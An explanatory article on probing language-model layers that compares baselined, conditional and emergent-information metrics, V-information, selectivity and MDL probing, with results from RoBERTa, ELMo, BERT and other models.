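# Baselined, conditional and emergent-information probing: how probing metrics rank the layers of language models

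## What does a probe do, and why does its score need a reference point?

Probing is a way to study what information a neural network's internal vectors contain. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a known property of a text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the vectors that a trained network computes for that text. If the probe does well on text outside its training data, the vectors contain usable information about that property. Researchers have applied probes to language models since about 2016, often to find which layers contain a given kind of information, usually by ranking the layers by probe score. But there are several ways to compute that score, and they can produce different rankings of the same layers.

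The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*). It receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and first looks up a fixed vector for each token in a table called the embedding layer, or layer 0. Each later layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of the layer below, mixing in information from other tokens in the passage. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. At layer 0 a token has the same representation in every sentence, but from layer 1 upwards its representation depends on the surrounding words, so these layers are called contextual layers.

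### From labelled sentences to a score for each layer

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) ran a typical experiment in *Conditional probing*. They studied RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019 whose base version has a layer 0 and twelve contextual layers. One property they probed for was coarse part of speech, which has 17 tags such as noun, verb and determiner. Their labelled data came from OntoNotes, a corpus of English with grammatical annotation.

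They ran the sentences through RoBERTa and recorded the representation of every word at all thirteen layers, averaging the vectors where RoBERTa splits a word into several tokens. For each layer they trained a separate probe on pairs of a representation and its correct tag. The probe family, meaning the set of functions from which training selects the probe, was linear. A probe of this kind multiplies the representation *h* by a matrix of weights *W*, adds a vector of constants *b*, and converts the 17 resulting numbers into probabilities:

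softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Training adjusted only *W* and *b*, while RoBERTa stayed fixed. Each probe was then tested on separate sentences by counting how often its most probable tag was correct.

Raw accuracy for part of speech was 90.8% at layer 0 and 96.8% at layer 1. It peaked at 97.6% at layer 4, then gradually fell to 96.9% at layer 12. But all twelve contextual layers are within 0.8 percentage points of one another, so their ranking depends on very small differences. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports similarly flat curves, with probes for individual parts of speech scoring about equally well at every layer apart from a slight dip in the last few.

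The high score at layer 0 needs explaining, since part of speech depends on context and layer 0 has none. John Hewitt's blog post on the same work, *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, gives the example of "record", which can be a noun or a verb. Layer 0 has one vector for both uses, so a probe on it has to give both the same tag. Its best choice is the tag that the word form has most often in the training data, called the most frequent tag (MFT), which is wrong for the other use. A token with any other tag is a non-MFT case.

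Non-MFT cases are uncommon in running text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, report that 86% of the distinct words in a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text have only one tag. The other 14% include many very common words and make up 55% of the running text, but they usually take the same tag. For example, "a" can be the name of a letter, but it is nearly always a determiner. Always guessing a word's most frequent tag is right about 92% of the time on this corpus, while the best taggers reach about 97%, which is roughly how well people do. These figures use a finer set of 45 tags and are not exactly comparable with RoBERTa's, but in both cases the word alone is enough to get most of the score, and context can add only the last few points.

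### What a high score can come from

A probe can score well on layer 0 even if the network is untrained. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) probed LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Some had been trained on tasks such as translation or predicting the next word, and others had random weights. Guessing each word's most frequent tag gave 89.9% accuracy on their data. A probe on layer 0 of the random network, where each word has an arbitrary vector, gave about 90.2%, and embeddings from trained networks gave at most 90.6%. An arbitrary vector identifies a word as well as a trained one does, so with enough labelled examples the probe can learn which tag goes with it.

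The untrained network reached 93.7% at its first contextual layer, only about three points behind the best trained network at 97.0%. Random weights contain no knowledge of English, but they do blend the vectors of neighbouring words into each representation. Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes were memorising which combinations of words went with which tags. They tested this by cutting the probe's training data to 1% of the sentences. The untrained network fell to 74.5%, well below the 81.8% that guessing the most frequent tag achieved with the same data, while the best trained network still reached 94.8%. They also trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and the untrained networks beat every trained one at this task.

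Both tests support their explanation and show that training does add something real. But a raw score can easily hide this, because most of the difference between a trained and a random network disappears when the probe has plenty of data. Raw scores can also mislead about how training affects the ranking of layers. In the untrained network, the first contextual layer beat the second by 93.7% to 90.5%, the same order that Zhang and Bowman found in most of their trained networks. Lower layers can therefore score higher because of the architecture, without any training.

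Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, set out to measure memorisation directly. Their control task for part of speech works as follows. For each distinct word in the corpus, draw a tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. Then relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of the word has its random tag. "Record" might become a preposition wherever it appears. Grammar is of no help with such labels, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its representation and memorising the arbitrary tag that belongs to it. Hewitt and Liang define the selectivity of a probe as the gap between the two tasks:

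selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer 0 and two contextual LSTM layers. On the first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes predict part of speech almost equally well, but the larger one can also learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Most of that capacity was unnecessary for predicting the real tags. With 10 hidden units, the probe still scored 97.2% on them, while its accuracy on random tags dropped to 80.6%.

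Selectivity is still in regular use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same control task to part-of-speech data, and *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of psycholinguistic features of words, uses selectivity rather than the raw score as its main measure. But Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a control task gives each word a single label, so "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a problem in the first place. The ideal probe for a control task only memorises each word's label, which makes the control task an odd reference point for a task where context matters.

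A different objection is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe, even though Hewitt and Liang designed the task so that only the probe could learn it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), replacing a trained model with a randomly initialised one substantially lowered control accuracy under all three probing methods. Hewitt and Liang's own results move in the opposite direction, with higher control accuracy on an untrained encoder than on ELMo, but they also show that the representation affects the score. This is a drawback for grading probes but useful for comparing layers, because a fixed probe's control accuracy then indicates how easy it is to recover word identity from each layer.

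### The question that Hewitt and Liang left open

Hewitt and Liang made that comparison between ELMo's two contextual layers, adding an untrained encoder that ran on ELMo's own word vectors. With a linear probe, the results in per cent were:

| Representation | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
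| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher than layer 2 on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Probes on layer 2 are barely more accurate than probes on an encoder with random weights, but their selectivity is almost 11 points higher. Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective across all their probes and both their tasks, but their figures include an exception. Their simplest probe for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically had a selectivity of 6.7 at layer 1 and 6.2 at layer 2.

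As a possible explanation, Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe may identify words more easily from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors than layer 2. Because word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, layer 1 could then give higher accuracy without representing part of speech any better. They left open whether the layers really differ in what they hold about part of speech or only in how easily a probe can read word identity from them.

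Selectivity, which subtracts control accuracy from real accuracy, does not isolate how much of a probe's accuracy came from context. Control accuracy is the rate at which a probe recovers arbitrary labels attached to words, which is different from how much of its real accuracy came from knowing the word.

The premise of the hypothesis, at least, holds up well in newer models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, ranging from BERT, a transformer from 2018, to Llama 3.1 8B. In English, the accuracy of linear probes at identifying a word's base form started between 80% and 100% and fell with depth in every family of models, most steeply in BERT and its relatives. Accuracy on inflection, such as tense or plural, stayed near 90% or above throughout. Li and Subramani caution that part of this contrast may arise because a probe has far more base forms than inflections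 to choose between. Even so, if word identity fades with depth, any property that a probe can partly guess from the word will seem to fade too. The problem extends beyond studies of grammar, because linear probes are now common in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue that these probes inherit many of the criticisms already raised against older probing work.

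### Three choices behind six metrics

Layer 0 is a natural reference point because it encodes the word's identity and nothing about its context. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of using such a baseline. In baselined probing, the researcher gives one probe the layer under study and another the baseline, then subtracts the second score from the first. In conditional probing, the researcher gives one probe both the baseline and the layer, then subtracts the score of a probe given only the baseline. A layer that no longer encodes word identity doesn't score lower for that under conditional probing, because the baseline supplies the missing information.

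Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, add two further choices. The baseline can be the layer just below in place of layer 0, which turns the metric from a global into a local one. And a study can report a layer's gain either as an amount or as a share of the gains of all layers, which makes it easier to compare tasks with different overall scores. The combinations they define are these:

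| Metric | Baseline | Treatment of the baseline | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global baselined probing (GBP) | Layer 0 | Subtract | Amount |
| Global conditional probing (GCP) | Layer 0 | Condition | Amount |
| Local baselined probing (LBP) | Previous layer | Subtract | Amount |
| Local conditional probing (LCP) | Previous layer | Condition | Amount |
| Emergent information, baselined (EMI-BL) | Previous layer | Subtract | Share |
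| Emergent information (EMI) | Previous layer | Condition | Share |

Three two-way choices would give eight metrics, but Kunz and Kuhlmann define shares only for the local ones, which leaves six. Global scores all start from layer 0, so adding them up would count the same information many times. Kunz and Kuhlmann compute all six metrics from accuracy. Hewitt and colleagues mostly use log loss, which penalises a probe for giving the correct tag a low probability. This lets them express a layer's gain in bits of usable information, or V-information.

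## In what sense does a probe measure information?

The idea of measuring information in bits comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study communication. In this theory, an outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a likely outcome carries little information and a rare one carries a lot. The entropy of a variable *T* is the average over its outcomes *t*:

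H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Suppose that "record" is a noun in 80% of its uses and a verb in the other 20%. The noun tag then carries 0.32 bits and the verb tag 2.32 bits, and the entropy of the tag is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for somebody who has seen a representation *R*. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

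I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

If the surrounding words always determine whether "record" is a noun or a verb, a representation that captures those words has 0.72 bits of mutual information with the tag. Layer 0 has 0 bits because its vector for "record" is the same in both uses.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proposed that the purpose of probing is to estimate this quantity. Nobody knows the true probabilities of tags given representations, but any probe that outputs probabilities provides a bound. The probe's expected log loss is the conditional entropy plus a second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones:

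log loss of the probe = H(T | R) + divergence

Because the divergence is never negative, H(T) minus the log loss is at most the true mutual information, and a better probe gets closer to it. Researchers should therefore always use the probe that performs best, however complex it is. This contradicts the common advice to keep probes simple. It also removes the worry behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, that a probe might learn the task by itself without finding linguistic structure in the representation. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, learning the task and finding the structure are no different.

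### Why no layer can hold more than the sentence

The same proposal has an awkward consequence. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that no function *f* can increase the mutual information between its input *X* and another variable:

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

This is because anyone who has *X* can compute f(X), and so can predict *T* at least as well as someone who has only f(X).

Hewitt and colleagues use an encrypted document to illustrate the problem. If the key is fixed, encryption and decryption are both functions, and applying a function to a text can't increase its mutual information with the topic. The encrypted and decrypted texts therefore have the same mutual information with the topic, even though a reader without the key can use only the decrypted one. Mutual information places no limit on the work needed to make a prediction, which can include breaking a code.

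Every layer of a network is a function of the input sentence, so no layer can have more mutual information with a linguistic property than the sentence has. Each layer is also a function of the layer below, so the mutual information between the property and all of a layer's token vectors together can only stay the same or fall with depth. A single token's vector can have more mutual information with the property at a higher layer, because the vector for "record" at layer 1, for example, depends on neighbouring words that don't affect its vector at layer 0.

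*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* also assumes that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two tokens in different sentences or positions. This is plausible, ignoring numerical rounding, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. A single vector would then be enough, in principle, to identify the whole sentence and the token's position in it, so it would have the same mutual information with the tag as the sentence itself. If the assumption holds at every contextual layer, ranking BERT's layers by true mutual information would put layer 0 last and all the others tied for first.

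The paper concludes that probing may not be a well-grounded way to study representations, but that it can still be used to find out how much a task depends on context. Its experiments compared BERT with controls that identify only the word, in eleven languages. The estimated information about part of speech was higher for BERT than for the control in only five languages. For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, BERT's estimate was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%. The paper's explanation for the part-of-speech result is that words are rarely ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes tagging an uninformative task for probing.

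That explanation is probably right but incomplete, because it can't account for the six languages in which BERT did not score higher. By the paper's argument, BERT's vectors contain all the information in the word's identity, and context surely adds at least a little in every language. The true difference must therefore be positive, and the estimates did not show it because the probes could not extract all the information. The experiment measured how much a particular probe could extract, even though its stated target was mutual information.

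Hewitt and colleagues start from the same inequality but draw the opposite conclusion, that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate because it can't distinguish between layers. In the accompanying blog post, Hewitt imagines boxes that receive hard logic puzzles, each asking which variables must be true and which false for a formula to hold. One box outputs a different serial number for every puzzle. Another outputs the solution, but in an unknown notation where "blep" might stand for true and "fren" for false. Someone with unlimited computing power would do equally well with either output, since the serial number identifies the puzzle and they could then solve it. For everyone else, the second output is far more useful because only the notation is left to work out. Hewitt argues that neural networks are often like the second box, and that a system knows "exactly what it makes easier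 to predict".

### Information that a limited probe can use

To turn this idea into a measure, one has to limit the work that a predictor may do. Yilun Xu and colleagues did so in 2020 with a theory called V-information, in which *V* is the set of functions that the predictor may use. In a probing experiment, *V* is the probe family. The V-entropy of a property *Y* given a representation *R* is the lowest expected log loss that any probe in the family can reach:

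Hᵥ(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(R)[Y]]

Here f(R)[Y] is the probability that probe *f* gives to the correct label, E is the average over all text, and "inf" (infimum) is the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. Hᵥ(Y) is the same quantity for a probe that receives no information about the input. The V-information from *R* to *Y* is the drop from one to the other:

Iᵥ(R → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | R)

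If *V* contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. Since Hᵥ(Y) does not depend on the layer, the layer with the most V-information is the one with the lowest conditional V-entropy.

A made-up example shows how this differs from mutual information. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the label is 1 if they land differently and 0 if they match. Layer 1 of a network stores the two results as separate numbers, and layer 2 stores one number that is 1 if the coins differ and 0 otherwise. Both layers determine the label, so both have 1 bit of mutual information with it. But a linear probe on layer 1 can't get its average log loss below 1 bit, the same as blind guessing, because neither coin alone predicts the label and a weighted sum can't express that exactly one of them is heads. For linear probes, layer 1 therefore has no V-information about the label and layer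 2 has 1 bit. The network's computation created that bit, whereas computation can't increase mutual information, by the data processing inequality. Similarly, decrypting a document can create V-information about its topic.

Xu and colleagues defined V-information for one input. Hewitt and colleagues needed a version for several inputs, because conditional probing gives the probe a baseline *B* together with the representation. The original definition uses a special null symbol to stand for an unknown input. With several inputs, it would need separate conditions for every combination that might be unknown, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the null symbol with an arbitrary constant, such as a vector of zeros, and proved that their definition agrees with the original when there is only one input. The conditional V-information of *R* given *B*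 is then:

Iᵥ(R → Y | B) = Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | B, R)

### Why the probe must be able to ignore an input

Extra information should never make the best available prediction worse. Mutual information always meets this condition because it allows the predictor to be any function, including one that ignores the extra information. A restricted probe family might not contain such a function, so the theory requires that, for any probe in the family and any fixed value of one input, the family also contain a probe that behaves as if that input always had that value. Xu and colleagues call this optional ignorance.

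Linear probes easily meet this requirement, because they can ignore *R* by setting all the weights on *R* to zero and adding to the constants whatever the fixed value of *R* would have contributed. A neural network can do the same if its first layer is trainable. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a network whose first layer has random, frozen weights fails the requirement. That layer mixes *B* and *R* together, and the trainable layers above can't separate them again.

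Given this requirement, it takes two lines to prove that conditional V-information is never negative. Let V₀ be the set of probes in *V* that ignore *R*:

Hᵥ(Y | B) = inf over f in V₀ of E[−log₂ f(B, R)[Y]]

≥ inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(B, R)[Y]] = Hᵥ(Y | B, R)

The first line uses optional ignorance, which means that predicting from *B* alone is the same as choosing among the probes that ignore *R*. The second line holds because *V* contains V₀, and the lowest value over a set can't be higher than the lowest value over a subset. Subtracting Hᵥ(Y | B, R) from both sides gives Iᵥ(R → Y | B) ≥ 0.

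### Estimating V-information from log loss

V-entropy is defined by the best probe in the family and an average over all text, and researchers have neither. They approximate the best probe by training one to minimise its log loss on labelled examples, and they approximate the average by averaging that probe's log loss over held-out examples. In the RoBERTa experiment of Hewitt and colleagues, the estimated V-entropy of part of speech was 0.336 bits per word at layer 0 and 0.117 bits at layer 4. A linear probe can therefore get 0.219 bits more information about part of speech from layer 4 than from layer 0.

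Giving a probe layer 0 as well as a later layer cannot raise the true V-entropy, but it can raise the estimate. When Hewitt and colleagues probed layer 4 for sentiment (whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative), adding layer 0 raised the estimate from 0.545 to 0.549 bits. For named entities, such as people and places, adding layer 0 to layer 8 raised it from 0.168 to 0.171. Imperfect training or the limited number of test examples could easily cause errors of this size, which are large enough to matter when layers have similar V-entropies. For part of speech, the estimates for layers 2 to 5 all lie between 0.117 and 0.119 bits, so their order means very little.

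### What accuracy leaves out

Many probing studies, including Kunz and Kuhlmann's, report accuracy rather than log loss. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it doesn't estimate V-information, because it depends only on whether the probe ranks the correct label first, not on how much probability the probe gives it. A probe that gives the correct label 51% and one that gives it 99% are equally accurate, but their log losses are 0.97 bits and 0.01 bits.

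This can change the ranking of layers. For part of speech in RoBERTa, Hewitt and colleagues obtained these results:

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | V-entropy (bits, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 97.6 | 0.117 |
| 11 | 97.1 | 0.154 |
| 12 | 96.9 | 0.161 |

Layer 1 has the lowest accuracy of the twelve contextual layers, but its V-entropy is better than that of layers 11 and 12. Its lead of 0.016 bits over layer 12 is several times larger than the errors described above. Probes on the last layers choose the correct tag slightly more often than probes on layer 1, but they distribute probability across the tags less well. Both measures rank layer 4 first, so either would identify the same peak layer. A similar reversal occurs for sentiment among layers 0, 1 and 2, where layer 1 has the highest accuracy, at 81.5%, but also the highest (worst) V-entropy, at 0.645 bits. These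 differences are too small to show much about RoBERTa, but they do show that when layers score similarly, their ranking on one measure is a poor guide to their ranking on the other.

A second problem with accuracy is that researchers normally train a probe to minimise log loss, even if they report accuracy, and the two goals can favour different probes. In the example with the coins, a linear probe on layer 1 could be right three times out of four by predicting that the coins differ whenever at least one is heads. But it would have to be confident about the case it gets wrong, and the probe with the lowest log loss assigns each label a probability of 50% every time. The proof of non-negativity would also work for accuracy if researchers selected the most accurate probe in the family. Since they select for log loss, an extra input can reduce accuracy even with perfect training and unlimited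 data.

Log loss has its own weakness, because a few confident mistakes can dominate it. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.1% loses 10 bits on that example, as much as it would lose on about 690 examples where it gives the correct label 99%. An overfitted probe can therefore have poor log loss but respectable accuracy. It makes sense to report both, as Hewitt and colleagues do, and to treat a ranking with more caution if it holds for only one of them.

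### How the choice of probe family changes the ranking

V-information depends on the choice of probe family. If one family contains another, the larger one has the same or lower V-entropy at every layer, by the argument in the second line of the proof. But layers need not benefit equally from a more powerful probe. In the coin example, layer 2 scores higher than layer 1 with linear probes, but the layers score equally with probes that have a hidden layer, because these can compute the comparison themselves. As the family grows towards the set of all functions, V-information approaches mutual information, and the contextual layers of a model like BERT approach a tie. A ranking of layers can therefore only reflect what a limited probe can extract.

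Researchers disagree about which limit to choose. One side prefers simple probes, usually linear ones. Hewitt and Liang argued that a large probe can memorise an arbitrary labelling of the vocabulary, so its success reveals less about the representation. Hewitt and colleagues, following Xu and colleagues, add that the statistical bounds on the error in estimating V-information are tighter for simpler families.

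The other side prefers expressive probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that if the goal is to estimate mutual information, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. But this position is much less appealing once one accepts that mutual information can't rank the contextual layers. In a separate 2020 paper, Pimentel and other colleagues proposed a less extreme version, which is to use several probe families of increasing power and report the results for all of them.

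Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. They deliberately don't name a correct family, and say researchers should choose one for reasons outside the theory. Choosing linear probes for part of speech, for example, means hypothesizing that a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector is enough to separate nouns from verbs. A family can also express a more specific hypothesis, such as Hewitt and Christopher Manning's 2019 proposal that the distance between two words in a sentence's syntax tree corresponds to the squared distance between their vectors after a linear transformation. Hewitt finds results most interesting when a simple family is enough to predict a complex property.

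### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

The 25-model study, which found that word identity fades with depth, also compared two types of probe. It covered English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish, and models from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B. At every layer, a linear probe and a small neural network with a hidden layer of 64 units each tried to predict a word's base form and its inflection.

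For inflection in English, the choice of family made little difference in most models. Halfway through BERT's base version, for example, the linear probe reached 97.7% and the neural probe 98.3%. For base forms, the differences were much larger. The table shows accuracy in per cent for BERT and for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Model and probe | Layer 0 | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
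|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, linear | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| BERT, neural | 90.6 | 88.8 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear | 84.5 | 79.9 | 61.0 | 65.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, neural | 79.2 | 95.9 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 73.1 |

In BERT, the neural probe's advantage over the linear probe grows from 4.8 points at layer 0 to 15.5 points three quarters of the way up. This suggests that part of the information a linear probe loses is still present in a form it can't extract. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, of these five depths, the linear probe does best at layer 0 and the neural probe does best a quarter of the way up.

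The study doubts the neural probe's extra accuracy because its selectivity is usually lower, which the study takes as a sign of memorisation. Halfway through BERT, selectivity for base forms was 13.4 points with the linear probe and 6.9 with the neural one. But selectivity is a poor guide for base forms, because naming them and doing the control task both reward a probe for recognising words. A representation that identifies words very clearly will do well on both. At layer 0 of Pythia-6.9B, the linear probe had a selectivity of −0.2 points but named 98.0% of base forms correctly, so low selectivity there can't mean that word identity is missing.

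The neural probe's results are also unreliable in places. At the last layer of GPT-2 small, it identified only 7.5% of base forms correctly, against 53.0% for the linear probe. A training failure is a more likely cause than the probe's limited size, because the same design reached 70.5% three quarters of the way through the model. Still, with 64 hidden units, the neural probe can't reproduce every linear classifier over a large vocabulary, so it isn't guaranteed to do better than the linear probe.

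Word identity isn't always easiest to decode at layer 0 either. In Russian, the linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B identified 31.5% of base forms at layer 0 and 96.0% a quarter of the way through the layers, before falling to 69.6% at the last layer. For models of this type, the study represents a word by the vector of its last token. If the model splits a word into several tokens, that vector contains no information about the earlier ones until a later layer combines them, which probably explains the low accuracy at layer 0.

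### Limiting the data and not the probe

V-information describes the best probe in a family, however many examples it takes to find that probe. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) consider it arbitrary to study only linear probes and propose limiting the amount of data instead. Both had worked on the 2020 proposal to estimate mutual information. They accept that the earlier proposal describes only what happens with unlimited data, when there is no point in using a trained network's representations.

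Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is defined for an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them after seeing *N* labelled examples. It is the agent's expected log loss without the representation minus its expected log loss with it. Unlike mutual information, it can rise when a network processes its input, and it can be negative. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that two independent fair coins match two thirds of the time. Before seeing the first coin, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to each result of the second, and its expected log loss is 1 bit. After seeing the first, it assigns 2/3 to a match and 1/3 to a mismatch, which raises its expected log loss to 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits.

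With more data, the measure approaches true mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the truth, and V-information if they don't. Pimentel and Cotterell traced how quickly it rises for part of speech and dependency labels in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, training probes on anything from a single example to a whole annotated corpus. Random word vectors started well behind fastText, a set of trained vectors that also ignore context, but slowly approached it as the data grew. The theory predicts this, because both kinds of vector identify the word and so have the same mutual information with its tag. For dependency labels with very little data, the measure was negative for BERT and similar models but positive for fastText. The vectors from BERT and similar models have many dimensions, and the probes overfitted the few examples.

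An ideal Bayesian agent averages over all the probes that fit its data. This is too hard to compute, so in their experiments Pimentel and Cotterell trained a single best-fitting probe for each case. Some of the negative values may come from this approximation.

### Minimum description length

In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov had already proposed another way to include the effort of learning, called minimum description length (MDL) probing. It measures how many bits a sender needs to transmit all the labels for a set of texts to a receiver who has only the representations. If a property is easy to learn from the representations, the receiver can soon predict most labels, and the sender needs few bits to correct the predictions.

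Gjinika, Arici and colleagues, in *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, describe the version called online coding. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into eleven growing portions, each of which includes the one before. The first contains 0.1% of the examples, and each later portion is about twice as large as the previous one, up to the full dataset.
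2. Charge log₂ *K* bits for each label in the first portion, where *K* is the number of possible labels. This is the cost of guessing blindly.
3. Train a probe on the first portion, and add up its log loss on the examples that are new in the second.
4. Train a fresh probe on the second portion, test it on the new examples in the third, and continue in this way to the end.

The sum of all these costs is the codelength. Since it grows with the size of the dataset, Voita and Titov also defined compression, which divides the cost of guessing every label blindly by the codelength. For *L* examples:

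compression = L × log₂ K / codelength

A compression of 1 means that the representations were no help, and higher values are better.

An invented example shows what MDL adds to V-information. Suppose 4,000 sentences each have one of two labels, so that encoding the labels by blind guessing takes 4,000 bits. On layer A, every probe has a loss of 0.2 bits per label, even the one trained on only four examples. The codelength is 4 + 3,996 × 0.2 = 803 bits, and the compression is about 5. On layer B, the probes do no better than guessing until they are trained on half of the data, when the loss also falls to 0.2 bits per label. The codelength is 2,000 + 2,000 × 0.2 = 2,400 bits, and the compression is 1.7. Estimating V-information from the final probes would rate the layers equally, whereas MDL rates layer A much higher.

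Zhang and Bowman had found a similar effect when they cut their training data to 1% and the untrained network fell far behind the trained ones. MDL builds this kind of test into the score. According to Gjinika and colleagues, Voita and Titov showed that MDL is robust to changes in the random seed and probe design. Gjinika and colleagues use MDL to track how three small language models learn grammar and learn to distinguish humorous sentences during training.

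Hewitt and colleagues point out that MDL still requires choosing a probe family. They regard it as a complement to V-information, and note that conditional probing would work with either. Pimentel and Cotterell object that the codelength grows without limit as data is added, while their own measure settles at a fixed value. Compression largely avoids this problem. In a very large dataset, the early labels, which take more bits to encode, make up a tiny share of the total, so compression approaches log₂ *K* divided by the V-entropy and ranks layers exactly as V-information does. The two measures can disagree only while the extra bits spent on early labels are still a noticeable part of the codelength, so any ranking by MDL depends partly on the size of the training set.

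## What changes when a baseline is conditioned on and not just subtracted?

The two global metrics both compare a layer with layer 0. In terms of a probe's accuracy on test data (Acc), global baselined probing (GBP) is:

GBPᵢ = Acc(layer i) − Acc(layer 0)

In global conditional probing (GCP), the first probe receives both layers, joined end to end into one longer vector:

GCPᵢ = Acc([layer i; layer 0]) − Acc(layer 0)

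Hewitt and colleagues give the second probe an input of the same length by filling the empty half with zeros.

If the score is log loss, the two metrics estimate quantities of V-information. Let *B* be the representation at layer 0, *R* the representation at the layer under study and *Y* the property:

baselined = Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | R) = Iᵥ(R → Y) − Iᵥ(B → Y)

conditional = Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | B, R) = Iᵥ(R → Y | B)

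GBP subtracts the same layer 0 score from every layer's score, so it ranks the layers exactly as raw probe scores do. GCP ranks each layer by the score of a probe that receives both that layer and layer 0, which can produce a different order.

Hewitt illustrates the difference with a four-word sentence in which "record" occurs once as a noun and once as a verb. A probe on layer 0 gives both uses the same tag, so it gets three of the four words right. Hewitt then imagines a representation that encodes a word's tag only when it differs from that word's most frequent tag, and is all zeros otherwise. A probe on this representation alone gets one word right, because the other three have the same vector. A probe on both layer 0 and this representation gets all four right.

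| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | |
| Representation | 25% | −50 points (baselined) |
| Baseline and representation | 100% | +25 points (conditional) |

A linear probe can do this because it scores each tag by adding contributions from the two inputs. For three of the words, the zeros add nothing, so the probe chooses the tag that scores highest from the baseline alone. For the fourth, the representation can add enough to outweigh the baseline. The baselined metric makes the representation look useless, although it encodes the only tag in the sentence that depends on context.

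### What the baseline still adds to the layer

The difference between the two metrics has a simple form:

conditional − baselined

= [Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | B, R)] − [Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | R)]

= Hᵥ(Y | R) − Hᵥ(Y | B, R)

= Iᵥ(B → Y | R)

This remainder is a conditional V-information with the two layers swapped, so it measures how much layer 0 helps a probe that already has layer i. In accuracy, it is Acc([layer i; layer 0]) − Acc(layer i). In Hewitt's example that is 100 − 25 = 75 points, which is the difference between the baselined score of −50 and the conditional score of +25.

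Conditional V-information is never negative, so in theory a layer's conditional score is at least as high as its baselined score. Estimates can break this rule by a few thousandths of a bit, as they did for sentiment at RoBERTa's layer 4.

The identity also implies that, for any two layers, the difference in conditional scores equals the difference in baselined scores plus the difference in remainders. If the remainder is the same at every layer, the two metrics rank the layers identically. They rank two layers in opposite orders only if the layer with the lower baselined score has the larger remainder, and the difference in remainders exceeds the difference in baselined scores.

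Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, derives a version for properties that are numbers, such as a date or a distance. Suppose a probe outputs a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½. Its log loss, measured with natural logarithms, is then its squared error plus a constant, so V-information is the drop in mean squared error. Dividing by the variance of the property gives

Iᵥ(R → Y | B) / Var(Y) = R²(B, R) − R²(B)

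where R² is the share of the variance that a probe explains. For such properties, conditional probing is therefore the familiar rise in R² when a regression gets extra predictors.

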